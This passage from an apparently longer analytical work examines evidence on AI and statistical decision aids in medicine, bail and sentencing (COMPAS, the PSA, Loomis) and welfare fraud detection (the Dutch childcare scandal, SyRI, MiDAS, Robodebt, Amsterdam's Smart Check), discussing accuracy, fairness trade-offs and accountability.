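The doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed better than they did. The 92 per cent figure is rough because it comes from three runs through six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined. Someone had also already questioned and examined the patients and written up the relevant facts. GPT-4 did better at combining information, the narrow task on which Meehl compared formulas with clinicians, but the trial didn't test whether it could collect that information.

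Later trials found larger gains. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the model's opinion came first and 82 per cent when it came second, compared with 75 per cent for those using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group that used it, so the trial provides no evidence that clinicians improved on the model's performance.

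Another trial asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The format of the advice made a large difference overall in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, but neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved doctors' accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors may adopt the model's wrong answers, so better average accuracy can hide new mistakes.

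All of these experiments used prepared cases. The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, where a program called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes in the background and warns them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

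A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI support. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, health workers who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The quality of clinicians' decisions improved, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had AI support and 2.0 per cent of the others, according to the medical news site ReachMD.

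The trial doesn't show that the program is useless, because with about 100 failures in each group, the result is compatible with anything from roughly 15 per cent fewer failures to 45 per cent more. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, and some missed diagnoses take longer than two weeks to cause harm. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one clinician says the program alerted her to a child's condition that might need surgery, and that she would otherwise have sent the child home. A child sent home like that might still seem well enough two weeks later.

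The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which, like GPT-4, is well behind the models available at the end of 2026, so these trials probably underestimate how good the advice could now be. They are better evidence of how clinicians respond to advice, which may change more slowly.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Bainbridge warned that operators' skills fade when a machine does the work, and colonoscopy provides an early test of this in medicine. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which software that highlights possible growths on the video raised that share from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent.

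A Polish study published in 2025 examined how doctors used to the software performed without it. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop, but other changes could. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a busier season or a different mix of patients might explain some of the decline. The study also does not show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just less attentive without the prompts, or how long the effect lasts. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

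Even if the loss is real, the software could still be worth using. Suppose it raises the detection rate by nine percentage points when it is on, and dependence on it lowers it by six when it is off. Patients as a group then benefit if doctors use it in more than 40 per cent of procedures. These figures come from different hospitals, so the threshold is only illustrative. The loss matters most when the software fails. In MASAI, a software fault left 342 examinations without a score, and radiologists read them in the standard way, which works only if they can still read well without help.

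### Who is legally responsible

A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from software generally remains legally responsible for the diagnosis. Courts typically ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have done the same, so following or overruling the software does not by itself determine whether the doctor was negligent. In the Kenyan trial, too, clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients.

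Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of the doctors they employ. They may also be at fault, for instance, if they install a sepsis model without testing it on their own patients. A patient can sue the manufacturer over defective software, but must generally prove that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult if a doctor saw the output and made the final decision. Sánchez describes accountability as spread across developers, the organisations that deploy the software and its users, whereas an identifiable clinician is responsible for an unaided diagnosis.

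The doctor's responsibility is less clear when the software controls how much human attention a patient gets. If a radiologist misses a cancer on a scan that MASAI's software scored as low-risk, the radiologist may have been careless. But a second reader might have caught it, and the health service chose not to use one.

Some software works without a specialist checking its results. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system examined 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the people without the disease. If such a system misses a patient's retinopathy, no specialist has misread the image, so the patient could only bring a claim against the clinic that relied on the system or the company that made it.

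## Predicting risk in bail and sentencing

In many American courts, judges receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. They see these scores mainly at bail hearings, soon after an arrest, and at sentencing, after a conviction. Like a sepsis alert, the score is officially only advice. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had sepsis, but a judge who jails a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released.

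### What a bail judge has to predict

At a bail hearing, the judge can release the defendant, require a deposit of money first, or jail the defendant until the case ends. The judge has to predict whether the defendant would return to court and, in most states, whether the defendant would commit a crime in the meantime. Guilt and punishment are decided later. Mistakes at the bail hearing can do serious harm. In New York City the average stay in jail is about two months, and people who wait for trial in jail are more likely to be convicted and have more trouble finding work afterwards.

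A judge has the current charge, the criminal record, and impressions from the defendant's manner and clothes. A risk score condenses the written information. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the most common scores, takes nine factors from the defendant's age and criminal history and weights them using past data. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that race and gender are not among them. The PSA rates the risks of a missed court date and a new crime on six-point scales, and flags the risk of violent crime with a yes or no. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, based partly on the local court's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate. This formula is a policy choice rather than a prediction because it sets the threshold.

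### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of how much machines could improve bail decisions. It uses records of 758,027 New York City defendants who had a bail decision between 2008 and 2013. Its model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

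New York law requires bail judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, so the model predicted missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so the paper's headline result of 24.7 per cent less crime refers to missed court dates.

The judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date. The judges and the model mostly agreed about low-risk defendants but often disagreed about high-risk ones. The judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released from this group missed a court date.

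This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, since they may have been reluctant to jail people. To show that a court could do better, the researchers had to compare the judges' choices with alternatives, which required knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

### The defendants nobody observed

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The data include outcomes, or labels, only for people whom judges released, just as a lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo. The records don't mention tattoos, so they show only that the young people who were released behaved well. A model trained on those records would wrongly treat young people with tattoos as safe to release.

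The researchers' first solution was to compare lenient and strict judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of their defendants, and what those people did after release is on record. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 more defendants in every 100 and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. If a court had taken the lenient judges' releases and jailed the same extra number, starting with those at highest predicted risk, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1 per cent. This calculation only jails people the lenient judges had released, so it doesn't require guessing how the defendants they jailed would have behaved.

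It assumes that the lenient judges weren't unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the records. The researchers checked this by training a model only on people whom lenient judges had released, and using it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges had released. The predictions would have been too optimistic if the lenient judges had this skill, but they were about right.

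The more ambitious calculation re-ranks everyone, so it would release some people the judges jailed. The researchers assigned these people the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. The results per 1,000 defendants are roughly as follows.

| | Jailed | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Model's ranking, same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
| Model's ranking, same number of missed dates | 154 | 113 |

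The filled-in outcomes could be too favourable, so the researchers also tested the worst case, assuming that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court if released. The gains shrank to about 14 per cent fewer missed court dates or 19 per cent fewer people in jail. They remained substantial because most of the improvement came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and whose behaviour was therefore known.

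Judges might also have had other goals. But using the model's ranking to decide whom to jail, with the same number of people in jail, would also have reduced re-arrests by 11 per cent and re-arrests for violent crimes by 15 per cent. The share of the jail population that was black or Hispanic would have risen slightly, from 88.9 to 90.1 per cent. Keeping that share at the judges' level would have preserved almost all of the reduction in re-arrests.

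The researchers then trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Jailing defendants in order of their predicted chance of being jailed worked better than the judges' actual decisions, although the model had learned only from those decisions. So whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps mood or a defendant's appearance, seems to have made their predictions worse. This supports the old argument that formulas predict better than people partly because they are consistent.

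These results come from a simulation in which judges follow the ranking perfectly. The actual judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the study compares the model with judges who had some statistical help. In a later analysis, the economist Ashesh Rambachan made the more cautious claim that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News. That figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the earlier study, but it is a weaker basis for replacing judges in general.

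Kleinberg and colleagues warn against applying their result to sentencing. A sentencing judge also considers retribution, deterrence and remorse, so a model that predicts reoffending better than the judge may still produce worse sentences.

### COMPAS and the false alarms

Some courts use risk scores in sentencing. One of the most widely used tools is COMPAS, sold by a company formerly called Northpointe. It derives its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

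In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges used it mainly to decide on release before trial. Its reporters matched the scores with later arrest records and treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the underlying counts.

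| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False alarm rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black defendants because, among people who were not arrested again, they were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups, since roughly 60 per cent of flagged people in each reoffended. It called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different score distributions. ProPublica answered that this was true but incomplete, because the label's accuracy for other people does not help a defendant wrongly labelled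 dangerous.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two kinds of equality conflict.

### Why both kinds of equality can't hold

Take any group in which a share p of people will reoffend. The model correctly flags p × (1 − miss rate) of the group. For each correct flag, it also raises (1 − precision)/precision false alarms. With a precision of 60 per cent, for example, there are 40 false alarms for every 60 correct flags. Dividing the false alarms by the share of people who won't reoffend, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's formula:

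false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two terms are the same for both. Their false alarm rates can then be equal only if their base rates are also equal or the model produces no false alarms.

Suppose group A has 1,000 people, of whom 500 will reoffend. A model with a miss rate of 40 per cent flags 300 of them. If its precision is 60 per cent, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who won't reoffend, a false alarm rate of 40 per cent. In group B, also 1,000 people, 400 will reoffend. With the same precision and miss rate, the model flags 240 of them and 160 of the 600 others, a false alarm rate of 27 per cent. The developer can change the model for group B to equalise the false alarm rates, but then its precision or miss rate will no longer match group A's.

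| | Precision | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (base rate 50%) | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Group B (base rate 40%), same precision and miss rate | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Group B, same miss and false alarm rates | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Group B, same precision and false alarm rate | 60% | 10% | 40% |

In the third row, flagged people in group B are less likely to reoffend than flagged people in group A, which is the unfairness Northpointe said it had avoided. The last row requires a model that is much better at recognising reoffenders in group B, so most of the reoffenders it misses would be in group A.

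By the same formula, most of the gap in Broward County would have remained even if COMPAS had had the same precision (61 per cent) and miss rate (37 per cent) for both groups. The false alarm rates would still have been about 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, a gap roughly three quarters as large as the one ProPublica found. Moving the threshold doesn't remove the gap either. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false alarm.

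*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error also affected precision, but it barely changed the false alarm and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and so do some of the flags counted as correct. No formula can correct for that without better information about who committed crimes.

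Whether equal precision or equal false alarm rates matter more depends on what a high score leads to. Equal precision seems a reasonable aim when a probation service has a fixed number of places on a helpful programme and wants to offer them to the people most likely to reoffend. When a high score can keep someone in jail, the false alarm rate measures how often the system harms people who would have done nothing wrong, and a rate of 45 per cent is hard to defend whatever the other group's rate is. A human judge whose predictions are equally reliable for two groups with different base rates will also have unequal error rates, though courts rarely collect the data that would show this.

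### Untrained people as a benchmark

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people, which neither side in that dispute had done. It recruited 400 participants online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice. Each read 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, giving their sex, age, charge and previous offences, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average. Pooling their answers for each defendant raised accuracy to 67 per cent, against 65.2 per cent for COMPAS. The participants' errors also differed by the defendants' race, although the descriptions didn't mention it.

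A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS with its 137 items. Dawes's crude models also needed only a few well-chosen facts. The formula's performance makes it harder to justify paying for a complicated product whose workings are secret.

Unlike judges, however, the participants learned after every answer whether they were right, which made the task easier. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, then changed the conditions. In one version, the task was to predict arrests for violent crime, and only 11 per cent of defendants were later arrested for one. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it, because they greatly overestimated the risk.

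Predicting that nobody will reoffend would also score 89 per cent on that task, so Lin and colleagues tested how well people could rank defendants by risk. In one set of cases, they gave people ten extra facts about matters such as work and drug use. The half of defendants whom people rated riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half that an established risk score rated riskiest contained 74 per cent. People seem able to match a formula when two or three facts are enough to make the prediction, but they gain little from more information. The studies tested online volunteers rather than judges, who have more experience but get hardly any more feedback.

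### Kentucky and Virginia

Better predictions help only if they lead to better decisions. Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges then changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that missed court dates and new crimes also rose somewhat.

The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of this modest initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, and quotes Stevenson's explanation that "judges were going back to their prior ways". Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and ignoring a score carried no penalty. Release rates alone can't show whether the judges had good reasons or disliked the advice.

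Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores influenced judges in felony sentencing in Virginia. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky changed its whole system at once, so other changes in the state could have affected the results. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers including Kosuke Imai and Eli Ben-Michael ran a randomised trial. For 30 months from 2017, court staff calculated a PSA score for every case but gave it to the judge in only some of them. The selection depended on case numbers, which a clerk assigned in order of arrival, so prosecutors couldn't influence it.

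The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. The researchers counted cash bail as correct if the defendant would have misbehaved on a signature bond, and as a false alarm otherwise. Nobody can observe those false alarms directly, but randomisation makes the analysis possible without doing so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges decide 1,000 cases with scores and 1,000 without, and that N people in each set would behave well on a signature bond. Judges give signature bonds to 600 of these people without scores and 620 with them. They therefore wrongly impose cash bail on N − 600 people without scores and N − 620 with them. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about equal in both sets, so it cancels out when we subtract, and the scores have prevented about 20 of these false alarms.

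Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation a little more often when they could see it, but they were no more accurate. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made in predicting who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who would have done neither. A large language model that the researchers tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judges, though models have improved considerably since then.

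The Dane County trial and the New York study tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a complex model on hundreds of thousands of local cases and compared it with judges at the same rate of jailing. The PSA formula adds up a few factors, and Dane County's version recommended cash bail much more often than judges imposed it. Since most defendants behave well, a harsher threshold will produce many false alarms even if the formula ranks defendants well by risk. The error count also gives an unnecessary cash bail the same weight as a missed violent crime. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad, and a county that accepted the higher figures might reasonably prefer the harsher recommendations. The trial is therefore better evidence against this recommendation formula than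 against statistical prediction in general, but it is a more realistic test than the New York study of what happens when a court adopts a score.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven it in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years. Loomis appealed, arguing that relying on a formula he couldn't examine violated his right to due process. Northpointe had kept COMPAS's calculations secret as commercial property, much as SCHUFA did with the calculations behind its credit scores.

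In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It noted that he would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). The court barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but allowed them to consider it when looking for offenders who could avoid prison, judging whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, or setting the terms of probation. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) adds that the court cited ProPublica's investigation and required the scores to come with warnings about the tool's limitations.

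The line that the court drew is hard to follow in practice. When prison is the alternative, a judge who decides that someone can't be safely supervised in the community has largely decided to send them to prison. The finding that the score made no difference also depends on the sentencing judge's explanation, and people are bad at identifying what influenced them. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so a defendant who suspects that a score was wrong can do little except appeal, which is difficult without access to the formula.

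A risk tool doesn't have to be secret to be accurate, though. The PSA's factors are public, and Dressel and Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy using two facts that any defendant could check.

### How courts use scores now

Dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted the PSA. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial in Utah to assess the PSA and look for ways to improve it. The researchers had access to all the information the judges had when making their decisions, which makes those decisions easier to model.

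Judges also use the scores for purposes other than prediction. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to handle competing institutional pressures. Bail judges have good reason to want protection from blame, because a murder by a released defendant makes the news, while unnecessary detention seldom does. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports a decision already made can shift blame to it, but the score can't improve that decision.

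## Flagging benefit claimants for fraud

Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims in the 2010s never saw the risk scores used to select those claims for review, unlike American judges, who see a defendant's risk score and can ignore it. Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for nurseries and childminders, and about 583,000 Dutch households receive it. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, pays in advance and checks later, so parents who receive too much have to repay the excess. The office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

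### How the model chose claims

Political pressure to stop fraud grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In April 2013 the benefits office began using a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits. The fullest public account of the model is a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

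Staff trained the model on thousands of past claims that caseworkers had judged correct or incorrect, using a list of possible warning signs. The model might learn, for example, that errors were more common when a family lived more than 10 kilometres from the nursery. Staff retrained it on newer cases over the years, so the weights kept changing.

Each month, before payments went out, the model scored the waiting claims from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Caseworkers checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, so the threshold depended partly on how many staff were free.

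The features for childcare included income, existing benefit debts, age, number of children, type of care, and whether the parent had a partner. Another was whether the parent was Dutch, with dual nationals counted as Dutch. Being foreign raised the score, though never enough on its own to get a claim selected. By October 2018 this feature no longer helped to predict errors in childcare claims, and the office removed it. A later letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), disclosed a second feature linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number. The office's own documents described it as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country.

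The people selected were disproportionately single, poor and foreign. The ministry attributes part of this to demographics, since poorer families receive the largest benefits, but concedes that bias may have played a role. That is plausible because most of the training examples came from claims that officials had chosen to check, and later from claims that the model had selected, with only some picked at random. If officials had been stricter with foreign parents, the model would have learned to predict more errors from them.

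### What happened to the families

Caseworkers knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. Hiding this information may have protected them from automation bias, but it also kept them from telling parents what had raised suspicion and from noticing when the reason was poor. Meanwhile, a new claimant could wait months for the first payment.

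The benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found that the model selected almost 93,000 claims in all, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and that officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. That rate may overstate the model's precision, since a claim could fail simply because papers were missing. The study examined 100 childcare benefits that officials had stopped after the model selected them. In 92 cases the office had asked for information, and 88 of those parents had sent no reply or an incomplete one. Only six of the 88 got a reminder, although the law required one before the office could stop the benefit. Thirty of the 100 parents challenged the decision, and 21 of them succeeded.

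Parents whose benefit was stopped could also end up in debt. Until the end of 2019, officials could reclaim an entire benefit because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €200 of the nursery's bill unpaid might have to repay it all. The office also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could bar them from paying in instalments. It gave this label after 3,085 of the childcare selections, or 12 per cent. During some periods, it automatically gave the label to any parent whose debt exceeded a certain amount.

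### How much of the harm came from the model

The model used to check Dutch childcare benefit claims selected more than 80,000 people. About 5,500 of them were among the 35,000 people on the official list of victims by January 2024, or roughly a sixth of the list. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) goes too far in attributing the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the model. Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, received a bill for over €100,000 in 2012, before the model existed. She told Politico, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database, that the ordeal took nine years of her life.

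Investigations led by people brought many other victims under suspicion. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the privacy regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how staff looking for organised fraud requested counts of claimants by nationality. In two investigations they obtained data on every claimant of a particular nationality. The regulator judged both this use of nationality and the model's nationality feature discriminatory.

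The benefits office compared 1,200 claims that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had selected in other ways, and found no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly. In childcare cases, however, officials marked 39 per cent of the model's claimants for a manual check of every future change, compared with 31 per cent of the others. One comparison group turned out to be unsuitable, and the office was investigating itself, though two outside professors checked the method. The study recorded what officials did but did not assess whether they were right.

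On this evidence, the model mainly determined who faced a check, while the repayment rules and the officials determined how much harm a check could do. If a caseworker had phoned a wrongly flagged family about a missing document and corrected only the actual error, the family would have suffered a delay. That doesn't excuse the use of the model, which exposed foreign parents to harsh treatment more often than Dutch ones. Fraud investigators also received its scores, contrary to what the ministry had told parliament in December 2021. The accounting firm PwC later found that this wider use had not directly led to benefit cuts.

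### Why the errors stayed hidden

The high share of corrected claims probably helped to hide the problem, since it looked like proof that the model worked. The office evaluated the model's technical performance and the money recovered, but hardly examined whom the model was selecting until late 2019. Claimants put little pressure on the office to do so, as the 93,000 selections led to only 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals. A parent who can't afford a lawyer and doesn't know what the office suspects will struggle to object.

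People who did ask got poor answers. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality feature in 2013, and the benefits office explained the concern away. When the privacy regulator asked in 2017, the tax authority said it didn't use nationality to select parents for extra checks and held no data on Dutch parents' second nationalities. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that these answers had been wrong or incomplete.

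### The SyRI judgment

Dutch judges had struck down another fraud detection system before the government fell. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies pool 17 categories of records, including those on work, taxes, housing and benefits. Software compared the records with a risk model and reported people who seemed worth investigating. The authorities mostly used SyRI and its forerunners on particular neighbourhoods. A risk report stayed on file for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned.

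Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the law behind SyRI. The state said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to it. The Hague District Court said in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it therefore could not check the state's description.

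The court accepted that fraud was costly enough to justify some intrusion into private life. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion, and the court held that SyRI failed this test because it was too opaque and too hard to verify. The court declared that the law had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The court did not find that SyRI had flagged the wrong people, which no one outside government could have shown without the risk model or the indicators. Its ruling put the burden on the state to make its system checkable, which seems right when only the state holds the evidence.

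### Fixed rules in Michigan and Australia

Two of the worst failures in benefit enforcement involved no machine learning. Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system applied fixed rules to claims and employers' records, going back as far as six years. If the records seemed to conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. It then imposed penalties and started collecting the money. The state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

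Bridge Magazine reported that an internal review of more than 20,000 of these findings showed 93 per cent were wrong, a precision of about 7 per cent. No human had reviewed those cases, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, so the figure shouldn't be applied to every case MiDAS handled. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were falsely accused. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and when they challenged the accusations, the state could produce no evidence.

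Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, miscalculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office holds yearly totals. The software divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The claimant then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

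The government had used averaging before, but staff had usually checked the results. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that officials had continued the scheme despite warnings that it was unlawful.

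In an interview with Delta, a news site at Delft University of Technology, the researcher Scott Robbins argued that people should not delegate decisions that need an explanation, such as an accusation of fraud, to machine learning. The cases in Michigan and Australia suggest that the same test should apply to any automated accusation. Their rules were simple enough for a programmer to explain, yet the accused still had to prove their innocence. Automation and the officials who chose it caused that failure and the rapid spread of a single mistake. Machine learning added subtler problems in the Netherlands, where the model could pick up nationality through other features and learn from its own earlier selections. Unlike in Michigan, a person decided every case in the Netherlands, but this did not protect the families.

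### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers there pass suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit homes unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often.

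Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 features, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and published a description in a national register of algorithms. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop the project.

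The city then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with investigators rechecking the flagged cases at no risk to the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the false alarm rate as 44 per cent for foreign applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones, even though the model didn't use nationality. Yet a flag was slightly more reliable for foreign applicants, so the fairness measures conflicted, as they did with COMPAS. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. It gave some training cases more weight, so that past errors by people with non-Western nationalities counted for less.

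The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do.

| | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men, foreign nationals |
| Reweighted model, on past applications | Men; nationality gap mostly gone |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Women, Dutch nationals |

In internal tests the reweighted model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But in the live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. This comparison is rough, because sources differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced their screening. If so, it can only be compared with their earlier record.

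The model probably flagged too many people because of its training data. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on so many bad cases scores ordinary applicants too high, and Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. If it had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 women and 98 of 800 men (invented numbers that fit that figure), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11 per cent of the time.

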